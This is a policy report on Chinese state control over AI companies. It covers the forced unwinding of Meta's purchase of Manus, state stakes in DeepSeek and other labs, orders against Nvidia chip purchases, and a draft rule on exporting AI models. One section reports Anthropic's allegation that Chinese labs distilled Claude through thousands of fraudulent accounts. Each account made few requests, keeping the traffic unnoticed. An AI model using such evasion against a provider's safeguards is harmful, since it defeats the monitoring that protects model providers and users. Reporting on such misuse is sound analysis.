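Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks for its user. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and launched Manus in March 2025. The company built the agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it isn't a frontier developer. But its case matters for frontier developers because it tested whether Chinese founders can sell an AI business to a foreign buyer.

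The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus in April 2025 as part of a $75 million round. In July, Manus said it had moved from Beijing to Singapore, and it laid off staff in China. It may have been trying to get away from Washington as much as from Beijing. Gordon (2026) notes in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that the US Treasury was reportedly examining Benchmark's investment and that a Singaporean company could more easily obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

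Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. It said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

### Four months from sale to veto

China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether a company exports technology when it moves a team and its know-how abroad, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). But the case ended under the foreign investment rules, which the NDRC administers.

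In March the NDRC summoned Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, to Beijing from Singapore, where both lived. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The exit bans depended on the summons because Chinese border officers could not have stopped the founders if they had stayed in Singapore.

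On 27 April the NDRC's office for foreign investment security reviews published a one-sentence decision that prohibited the purchase and required the parties to reverse it, without giving detailed reasons. China's Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final, so the companies had no ordinary way to appeal. Officials reportedly set a preliminary deadline of several weeks and wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state (The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*).

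Meta maintained that the purchase had fully complied with the law but began to reverse it anyway. The order alone probably doesn't explain this, because China could not have enforced it directly against Meta in California or Manus in Singapore. The exit bans gave the founders a strong personal reason to cooperate. Meta's apps are blocked in China, but Chinese companies buy a lot of advertising on them, which gave Beijing another possible way to pressure Meta. There is no public evidence about which of these mattered most to Meta.

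### How much of the sale came undone

Reversing the deal was difficult because the parties had already completed it. Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and earlier investors, including Tencent and the venture firm HongShan, had received their money.

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of it. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. About a week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) described a $2 billion plan involving three early backers, HongShan, Tencent and ZhenFund. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have reversed both the sale and its move to Singapore.

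On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users it would delete data they had created since the sale, to comply with regulations in certain jurisdictions, and gave them until 23 August to make copies (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)). By early September, about four months after the order, the founding team was running the company. The original deadline had been several weeks.

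The separation of the two businesses therefore seems real, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes Manus's shareholder structure as unresolved and mentions talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder. It is also unclear how much Meta recovered and whether the founders may travel again. Some effects can't be reversed, because Meta's engineers worked with the Manus team for months and will remember what they learned.

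Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence of Chinese state control over an AI company, because a foreign buyer with no duty to please Beijing gave up a business it had already paid for. Beijing had stopped Ant's listing in 2020 without needing a foreign company's cooperation.

### A holding company abroad, a business in China

Chinese start-ups that want foreign investors have usually had two layers. The upper layer is a holding company registered abroad, typically in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Founders and foreign venture capital firms own shares in the holding company. The lower layer is an operating company in mainland China, which employs the staff, holds the licences and earns the revenue. If Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of the business, contracts rather than shares may connect the layers.

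Officials have direct power over the operating company. They can inspect it, refuse it a licence or arrange for a state fund to buy a golden share in it. They have much less power over the Cayman company at the top. If the founders sell it to an American buyer, the buyer also gets the Chinese business, although nothing changes on the Chinese register.

Beijing can still obstruct such a sale by putting pressure on whatever remains in China. For a laboratory like Moonshot, that would be nearly everything that makes it valuable. Manus had moved its headquarters and closed much of its Chinese business, so officials had less to threaten, which may be why they took the unusual step of holding its founders.

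Removing the foreign layer makes it simpler for the state to control a company, because a foreign buyer would then have to acquire shares in a Chinese company. According to WireScreen, StepFun dismantled its two-layer structure in April 2026, when regulators were pressing companies with holding structures abroad. Shanghai state investors and the state insurer China Life had joined its funding round in January. StepFun was also reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong, where Zhipu had already listed as a company incorporated in China. StepFun may have reorganised partly to please regulators and partly because its listing plans no longer required a foreign parent.

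Moonshot was reportedly considering the same change in August. MiniMax has kept its foreign parent, and in July it completed a HK$16 billion sale of shares and convertible bonds. The pressure has evidently neither forced every company to reorganise nor prevented MiniMax from raising money.

### American money and two governments

Days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering whether to require Chinese AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. Moonshot and ByteDance had already received warnings, according to Gordon's account of the report. The Next Web traced the policy to the investigation into Manus, but noted that Reuters had not verified it. If the report is correct, officials began restricting these companies through informal orders before any general rule existed.

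The warnings are hard to evaluate because Washington had already restricted the same investments. Since January 2025 the United States has barred its investors from backing many Chinese AI and chip companies (Lazarus, 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*). An American fund that stays out of Moonshot may be obeying Washington, Beijing or both. Investors from Europe or the Gulf would be a better test. If they kept buying shares in Chinese laboratories after April 2026, Beijing's policy would seem to be aimed specifically at Americans, but if they stopped as well, founders would have reason to think that it covered foreign money in general.

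### DeepSeek accepts outside investors

DeepSeek took no outside money for its first three years, because Liang Wenfeng paid for it out of his hedge fund. By the spring of 2026 it needed more computing power, and larger companies were hiring away its researchers. It had promised employees share options, but nobody could value them without a market price, which selling shares would provide (Dongcha Beating's *DeepSeek Raises 100 Billion Yuan, a Step Closer to Listing* (2026)).

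The round closed in June and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, report earlier speculation that China's state semiconductor fund would lead the round. In the end, Tencent was the largest outside investor with 10 billion yuan, followed by the battery maker CATL with 5 billion.

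TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) sets out the terms, which The Information first reported. Commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They receive some financial information and preference in later rounds, but they have no vote in DeepSeek and can't sell for five years. The only exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund with initial capital of 60 billion yuan. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly, can vote and has no lock-up.

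Reuters could not immediately verify these terms. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Closes* (2026) reports that in July the company register showed the fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28% and the investors' partnership with 8.52%. This supports the reported structure, although the register doesn't list voting rights. Bloomberg's sources also said the fund had votes that Tencent and JD.com lacked, according to Techmeme's *Sources*, a headline summary.

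The fund seems to have paid roughly the normal price for its stake. Reports put its contribution more exactly at 0.98 billion yuan, or 0.28% of a 350 billion yuan valuation, which fits the size of the stake. That valuation is at the top of the range of 320 to 350 billion yuan that Securities Times' *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* (2026) calculated from other investors' disclosures. The CAC's fund, by contrast, got its golden share in ByteDance for a token sum.

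### What a 0.28% vote can do

WireScreen calculated in August that Liang held 81.6% of DeepSeek's operating company, counting shares he owned through other entities. If each share carries one vote, he had about 290 times as many votes as the fund. He also manages the partnership that holds the commercial investors' shares, so he can presumably vote those too. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for major changes such as a merger or an amendment to the charter. A shareholder therefore needs more than a third of the votes to block one, far more than the fund has.

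Even without a veto, the stake could give officials useful information, as a golden share can. A direct shareholder in a Chinese limited liability company has a legal right to read and copy its charter, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, board resolutions and financial reports. Those who invest through Liang's partnership have no such right against DeepSeek itself.

The law also allows a company's charter to distribute votes differently from shares. DeepSeek could therefore have given the fund a veto over particular decisions or a seat on the board, however small its stake. ByteDance's charter did something similar for a holding of 1%. But no public document shows that the fund has these or any other special rights in DeepSeek. If the company lists in Shanghai in 2027, as it reportedly plans to, its prospectus should reveal much more.

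Angela Huyue Zhang, who also wrote the study of China's campaign against its platforms, thinks the state's purpose is to coordinate DeepSeek with the rest of the Chinese AI industry. In *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026), she notes that the fund's capital came from a state semiconductor fund meant to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. If DeepSeek adapts its widely used models to Chinese chips, developers who use those models have more reason to buy the chips.

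This explanation is plausible, but DeepSeek's use of Chinese chips can't show that the vote has any effect. The company was already adapting its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips before the fund invested, and American export controls gave it a commercial reason to do so. By October it reportedly planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips while still looking for more from Nvidia. If DeepSeek turned down Nvidia chips that Liang wanted and it could legally buy, that would be a clearer sign of influence.

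### A second and larger round

DeepSeek soon began raising money again. In July it told several investors that it was suspending the talks, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told earlier investors, as Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The talks resumed quietly in August. The round raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), and the change appeared on the company register in November.

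State money had a much larger part in this round, making up 27% of the total, or roughly 28 billion yuan, according to Liu (2026) in *Has DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Round Closed?*. The 31 investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the brokerage CITIC Securities. They all invested through a new partnership and received no votes, Zheng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Closes: Who Are the 31 Investors?*. The state-backed investors put in nearly thirty times as much as the national fund had in June, but they have less formal say than the fund.

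The table shows who held DeepSeek after each round. IT Home's *DeepSeek's New Funding Round Closes, Liang Wenfeng Keeps Absolute Control* (2026) gives Liang's later share. The later figures for the first partnership and the national fund are based on the assumption that neither bought more shares.

| Shareholder | After the June round | After the second round | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
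| Liang, directly and through other entities | 81.6% | 67.4% | Liang |
| First investors' partnership | 8.5% | 7.0% | Its manager, a company that Liang controls |
| Second investors' partnership | – | 17.3% | The same manager |
| National AI fund | 0.28% | 0.23% | The fund |
| Others | about 10% | about 8% | Not public |

Liang's own share fell, but he probably controls about 92% of the votes through the shares in the first three rows. The fund may have bought more. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by slightly more than the new partnership's stake accounts for, and the difference is 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the price of the round. The partnership was the only new shareholder, so an existing one presumably bought the rest. That amount is close to the fund's first investment, but no report names the buyer. If the fund did buy it, its stake would be about 0.39%,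 still too small to block anything.

The negotiations suggest that state investors wanted a stake in DeepSeek more than the company needed their investment. Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Closes*, reports that DeepSeek vetted its backers and generally refused to negotiate terms. One state investor stayed out because its policy barred it from investing through such a structure. Dongcha Beating also reports that a state-backed fund offered 3 billion yuan in the first round, received only a company email address and heard nothing more.

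These stories show that Liang can refuse state money on commercial terms, but not that he could refuse a demand from the leadership. He turned away a state-backed fund, but he gave the national AI fund a vote that he denied to Tencent, which had invested ten times as much. He may have done so because officials insisted, or because he expected a small, visible state stake to protect the company.

### State money in the other laboratories

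DeepSeek had the smallest state holding WireScreen measured among the five independent developers in August. Moonshot had the largest, though its direct share register did not show it. The table gives the holdings and what is known about control.

| Company | State holding traced by August 2026 | How the state holds it | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Directly, through the national AI fund | Liang Wenfeng |
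| Moonshot | 18.1% of the Beijing company | Eighteen government bodies, all through funds or partnerships | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of the Beijing company |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Named in its listing prospectus | Eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2% |
| StepFun | Not yet known | Shanghai state funds and China Life joined its January round | Unclear until the new register is available |
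| MiniMax | No figure given | – | Yan Junjie's shares carry extra votes, 72.1% of the total when it listed |

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships among them to their own investors and found that the national pension fund indirectly holds 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7% and the central agency for state-owned companies 1.3%. The other fifteen government bodies it found hold 1% or less each.

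WireScreen gets these figures by multiplying the stakes at each level. If a city owns 20% of a fund that owns 10% of a company, for example, the city has an indirect 2% interest in the company. But the city usually can't cast 2% of the votes, because the fund's manager decides how to vote the whole 10%, and the city may have no right to instruct the manager. The pension fund probably invested to earn a return for pensioners, and a district office that holds 0.1% may know little about Moonshot's models.

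Even if all eighteen bodies could vote and voted together, Yang would still have a majority of the Beijing company. The figures also leave out the holding company abroad. The bodies could still influence Moonshot if the central government told them to sell their shares or to withhold money from its next funding round. That would be more likely to matter if the company were short of cash than if investors were competing for its shares.

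The state's holding in Moonshot is about 65 times as large as the national fund's in DeepSeek, but the DeepSeek holding may give officials more influence, because the fund has a direct vote and access to company records. The size of either holding is a poor measure of the company's obedience. ByteDance and Moonshot reportedly received the same kind of warning about American money, although the state's stakes in them are very different, and the power to block the Manus sale didn't come from owning shares.

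### Fewer ways to sell, and reasons to start abroad

The sale of Manus was one of the most valuable open to a Chinese AI start-up. The company's valuation had risen from about $500 million to $2 billion in less than a year. The planned buyback was at the same price, so the company may not have lost much value on paper, but founders who have to return the money lose the main benefit of selling. Early investors had also received their profits and were then asked to put money back in. Meta probably lost little, and its shares rose by 0.5% on the day of the order.

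Founders can still sell shares on a stock exchange, as those of Zhipu and MiniMax can, but this is a less certain way to get paid. Zhipu's shares reached HK$2,980 in June 2026 and closed at HK$485 on 20 October, a fall of more than 80%. Most start-ups never become large enough to list. If foreign companies can't buy them, their founders have to find a Chinese buyer, which may offer less if fewer companies are bidding.

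The loss of foreign capital seems to matter less for the strongest laboratories. DeepSeek raised about 156.5 billion yuan in six months from investors who were overwhelmingly Chinese. But its success is weak evidence of how small companies with unproven ideas, which foreign venture capital firms have often backed, will fare. These start-ups may suffer most from the combined American and Chinese restrictions, and the harm is hard to see because many will never get started.

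Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the start rather than move later, as Manus did. If a founder hires the first engineers in Singapore, Chinese officials have a weaker claim over the technology, although they could still hold the founder on a visit home. The company would also be further from China's engineers, customers and state money. To estimate how many founders choose to start abroad despite these drawbacks, researchers could compare where Chinese graduates of the same universities registered their first AI companies before and after April 2026. A rise in foreign registrations would suggest that China is losing new companies because of the Manus order, unless founders in industries without such restrictions moved abroad at the same rate.

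## From informal orders to export rules for Chinese models, 2025 and 2026

Chinese officials often direct AI developers through unpublished instructions, as they reportedly did when they warned Moonshot and ByteDance about American investors. From September 2025, they also used such instructions to tell the country's largest technology companies not to buy certain Nvidia chips, although the companies were short of computing power. Officials first discussed limits on exporting AI models in private meetings, but in October 2026 they published a draft rule and asked for comments.

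### Orders to stop buying Nvidia chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most frontier developers use to train their models. American export rules keep its best chips out of China, so it has designed less powerful ones that the rules allow. One is the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that companies can also use for AI. In mid-September 2025 the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing it and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

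The companies seem to have obeyed within days. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*, which cites the Financial Times, reports that they told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip. This is better evidence of obedience than a charter amendment or a pledge, because the companies gave up computing power they had been preparing to buy.

The order's scope is less clear. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases* says the order went further than earlier guidance, which concerned only a chip called the H20. A less reliable summary, *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers*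 (2025), says that the order covered both chips and that ByteDance could no longer put Nvidia chips in new data centres. Officials didn't publish the order, so outsiders can't check these accounts against its text.

The H200 was a harder decision for Beijing because it is a much better chip, the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and Trivium China, a consultancy, said officials in Beijing were struggling to decide whether to let it in. The same week, the Financial Times reported that China had added AI chips from Huawei and another domestic maker, Cambricon, to an official procurement list. In January 2026 officials asked some companies to halt their H200 orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026).

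| Chip | What officials told companies | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000D | September 2025: stop tests and cancel orders | Companies told suppliers to stop work |
| H200 | January 2026: halt orders | Nvidia had no revenue from the chip in China by May |
| H200 | July 2026: limited purchases possible, with reasons | Number of chips delivered not public |
| RTX Pro 5500 | September 2026: report planned purchases; approval likely | Number of chips delivered not public |

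Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, reported the lack of revenue and added that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". Her statement is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports, but it isn't a very good measure of obedience, because Chinese customs officers could have stopped the chips at the border whatever Alibaba wanted. The cancelled orders of September 2025 are a better measure because the companies had to cancel them themselves.

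### Renting abroad what they could not buy at home

The orders hurt the companies less than one might expect from the number of cancelled chips, because the companies could train models on better chips in other countries. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai that July, found that frontier training still relied largely on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Chinese laboratories got access to these chips through partners abroad. Engineers at the conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the international leaders.

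Companies could therefore follow an instruction about purchases and still avoid much of the dependence on Chinese chips that it was meant to create. The rentals were hardly secret, so officials must have known about them and appear to have tolerated them. They may have cared more about protecting Chinese chipmakers' sales at home than about where a laboratory trained its next model.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200 chips after all. Companies had to say how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell processors. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that applicants also had to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. A Shanghai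 lawyer told the same newspaper that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon.

Beijing relaxed the restriction after about six months. Demand from the companies helped to change its mind, according to two people who spoke to The Information. The companies appear to have complied, which fits Zhang's description of Chinese platforms as "pliant", but their need for chips weakened the case for the restriction. A state that relaxes an order because obeying it does too much harm still controls the companies, but that control is less useful than their initial obedience suggests.

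The industry ministry used a similar procedure in September for the RTX Pro 5500, a chip for high-end professional computers. It asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report their planned purchases and told some companies it intended to approve them, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, attributes the change to AI companies' tight supply of computing power. By then the informal order had become something like a licensing system, although the ministry had published no criteria.

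In November, Washington cut off much of Chinese companies' access to rented Nvidia chips by tightening the rules on remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance then began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned spending on buying and renting Nvidia hardware. Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

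Unnamed people described these plans, and companies may revise them. Still, an American restriction seems to have pushed Chinese developers towards Chinese chips more strongly than Beijing's orders had. Those orders left companies with a good substitute, which the American rule threatened to remove.

Because both governments restrict chips, it is also hard to tell how much each contributes to Chinese firms' shortage of computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) forecasts that the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use, or twelve times as much if Washington enforces its controls strictly and stops licensing H200 chips. Beijing's orders must account for some of the shortage, since companies went without H200s that Washington was willing to license. But those few hundred thousand older chips would have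 closed only a small part of the gap.

### A summons over a phone assistant

Officials have also summoned companies to meetings over new AI products, a formally mild measure that regulators relied on in their campaign against platforms. In December 2025 they summoned ByteDance over an AI assistant in ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. Their main concerns were cybersecurity and data security, followed by possible competition problems, according to MLex's *Chinese authorities summon ByteDance over AI assistant in new ZTE smartphone* (2025).

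The assistant was an agent that could operate the phone for its user. An agent that orders a meal or pays a bill may have to read the screen and operate other companies' apps. It can then see private messages and payment details, and those companies may lose direct contact with their customers. China's registration tests mostly check what a chatbot writes and were not designed to find these problems.

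ByteDance's main Chinese unit already had a state-nominated director on its board, but officials summoned the company only after it had begun to roll out the assistant. The director may not have known about the product, or may not have considered it his responsibility, since his clearest powers concern content. The case is weak evidence of how far a summons can change an AI product, because other companies had their own reasons to keep the assistant out of their apps. If ByteDance restricted what the assistant could do, pressure from officials would not be the only cause.

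### User data that went to Claude

The CAC's most serious known investigation of AI developers began with a report from an American competitor. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. It alleged that seven Chinese companies had relayed their customers' requests to Claude to collect its answers, which Anthropic called illicit distillation. A person who typed a question into a Chinese chatbot could therefore have unknowingly sent it to an American company.

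Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, gives the volumes that Anthropic alleged:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | about 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | – |
| Xiaomi | just over 400,000 | – |

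The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. They can have contributed very little, since the five figures in the table add up to roughly the 190 million total. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot across 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about as many as an ordinary user might make, which helps explain how the traffic could go unnoticed.

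ByteDance was not among the seven, which is consistent with Zhang Yiming's statement that the company would not use distillation. However, Anthropic could report only what it detected on its own systems.

The CAC summoned all seven companies and soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing people with knowledge of it. CAC staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency that relayed the Western reporting, said the staff feared that the companies had exposed sensitive military, police and business data to the United States. The Israeli news site ynet reported that the forwarded questions allegedly included information connected with military sites.

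Alibaba's alleged traffic was more than four times that of DeepSeek and Moonshot combined, but the CAC did not focus on Alibaba. One of the reporters who broke the story attributed this to the detailed examples Anthropic gave about the other two. If so, the CAC cared more about the content of the questions than their number. The public evidence also doesn't rule out that Alibaba's size and influence protected it.

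The government had publicly taken a different position on distillation itself. On 8 September American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of extracting the output of American models on a large scale, possibly with Beijing's knowledge. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, answered the next day that Washington should not make false accusations. The reported investigation does not directly contradict her, because the CAC was asking whether Chinese data had left the country. A company could distil a foreign model without breaking the rule on data exports if its own staff wrote the questions.

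If Anthropic's account is right, none of China's existing controls had alerted the CAC to this conduct. DeepSeek's traffic came in July, weeks after a state fund had bought a voting stake in the company. On 6 July the CAC had praised the way DeepSeek screened its training data. A state shareholder can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings, and a regulator can test a chatbot's answers, but neither would show which model had produced an answer. Anthropic could see the traffic because it arrived at its own servers.

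Some officials may have known about the distillation and tolerated it because it helped Chinese laboratories catch up. If so, the state failed more in passing information to the CAC than in collecting it. Either way, the CAC learned from a foreign company's public report that military information might have leaked.

The investigation was still open on 22 September, with no penalty decided, and no outcome appears to have become public since. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not comment. The CAC handles most summonses through quiet corrections, so the companies may have made internal changes even though no fine has been published.

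### From private talks to a published draft

In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered open and closed models, including some not yet released, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three people familiar with the discussions. Officials also brought up limiting who could fund AI start-ups. One source said they discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

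Legal scholars had suggested a possible design in May, at a discussion summarised in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, and more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only in China.

Later in July, reports described more specific ideas. Officials had talked to the companies about limiting foreigners' ability to download model weights while still letting customers abroad use the models online, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* also describes a proposal to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.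 Another proposal would have tightened supervision of foreign takeovers, especially of agent developers such as Manus.

These reports were hard to reconcile with the leadership's public statements. At the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, and the heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that Xi's speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster reads the two demands as equally serious and thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance them. Since the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, people had been predicting that Beijing would force companies to close their models, but companies had continued to release open ones.

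The draft of October 2026 was milder than the ideas reported in July. It made open release easy instead of limiting downloads, and it offered simple permits to companies that send chip designs abroad for manufacture. The companies had attended the talks and may have persuaded officials. Officials may also have suggested strict options that they never expected to adopt. The chatbot rules of 2023 also became milder when the final text dropped the draft's most damaging requirement.

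### The draft catalogue and the duty already in force

China's export catalogue restricts many more technologies than it bans, as CSET notes in its translation. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. The Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement No. 48* (2026) did two things that news reports sometimes treated as one.

It published a draft revision of the catalogue, open for comments until 15 November. The draft's new bans and licence requirements have no legal effect until the ministries adopt a final version.

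It also created a temporary duty to register, which took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register on the ministry's website before it exports any technology on the draft list, and the duty includes exports that had begun but were not complete. It applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
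- it licenses Chinese technology for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China becomes a foreign entity;
- the ministry requires registration in some other case, "by notice or other means".

The company must name the recipient and the country, and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price. The change-of-control condition covers sales like that of Manus if the technology is on the list. Under the new duty, the ministry should learn of such a sale before it happens, instead of having to undo it afterwards.

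The last condition keeps some of the old informality. A company can tell from the text whether the other three apply, but it can't know in advance what the ministry will add by notice. Officials could use this power to demand registration from a single developer without changing the published text.

Across all three fields, the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. The bans would cover AI that generates and alters malicious code, and the restrictions would cover AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (2026). The ministry argued that hostile groups could use such tools against essential infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) connects the draft with official alarm about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos,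 one of the models Washington had restricted through export controls that June. The ministry called the revision routine and said it targeted no country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

### Which models would be restricted

A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, Yuyuan Tantian, explained the draft on 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, summarises its account of the thresholds. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

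- its training used more than 10^26 computing operations;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

The compute threshold is the same as in California's SB 53. Few Chinese models are likely to reach it soon. Take a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

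6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirty-fifth of the threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on about 520 trillion tokens, or use about 1.1 trillion active parameters with the same data. The formula leaves out the training that developers do after this stage, but that training would need more than thirty times the computing power of the main run to reach the threshold. Of the three tests, therefore, only total size or ranking could bring this model under the rule.

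Many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights at a time, so their total size can be much larger than their active size. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, had about 32 billion active parameters but 1 trillion in total, half the proposed limit. A developer with a model close to 2 trillion parameters could stay below the limit by making it slightly smaller, perhaps with little loss of quality.

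The top-ten test is the hardest to avoid without making a worse model, and also the hardest to apply. A company can calculate its training compute and parameter count before training begins, but its ranking depends on the benchmark and on what competitors release in the meantime. A model that ranks ninth when its developer applies for a permit could be fifteenth a few months later. The test also restricts more Chinese models as they improve. If American laboratories held five of the top ten places instead of nine, it could restrict five Chinese models instead of one.

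The draft would also control exports based on training data, whatever a model's size or ranking. It would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the category most sensitive for national security, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data". A small model trained on a ministry's records could therefore face a stricter rule than a much more capable general-purpose one. The draft would restrict the export of agents above a certain level of performance and ban the export of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

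### What counts as an export

The ministry says the decisive question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. It treats the main ways of reaching foreign customers very differently from one another.

| How people abroad would get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, website or programming interface (API) | Not an export of the model |
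| A small version that runs on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Technology already public through open-source release or a paper | Outside the controls |
| New open release of a restricted model | Restricted, with a near-automatic permit |
| Deployment on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Restricted, with a near-automatic permit possible |
| Other local deployment abroad, such as on a foreign customer's servers | Restricted, with an ordinary licence |

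The exemption for online access protects the companies' foreign revenue and keeps the weights on computers the companies control. A company can also cut off a customer who misuses the service. But online access allows foreigners to use a model for hacking, one of the dangers the ministry cited as a reason for the controls. It also lets competitors distil the model, as Chinese companies allegedly did with Claude.

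The draft's treatment of open release looks stranger. Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, including foreign armed forces, but the draft would make this easier than installing the same model for one bank in Singapore. Once the developer has published the weights, the bank could download them, so the ordinary licence matters mainly for models that a company keeps closed, such as a specialised version for a large customer. If that licence is slow to get, a company that wants to sell abroad would have one more reason to publish.

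Officials probably accept this because they see open models as useful to China. Free models attract foreign developers, who may then build on Chinese technology and keep using it. Strict limits could damage that strategy and hurt the start-ups and research institutions abroad that now rely on Chinese models. Catherine Thorbecke describes this danger in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026).

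### A veto or a notice system

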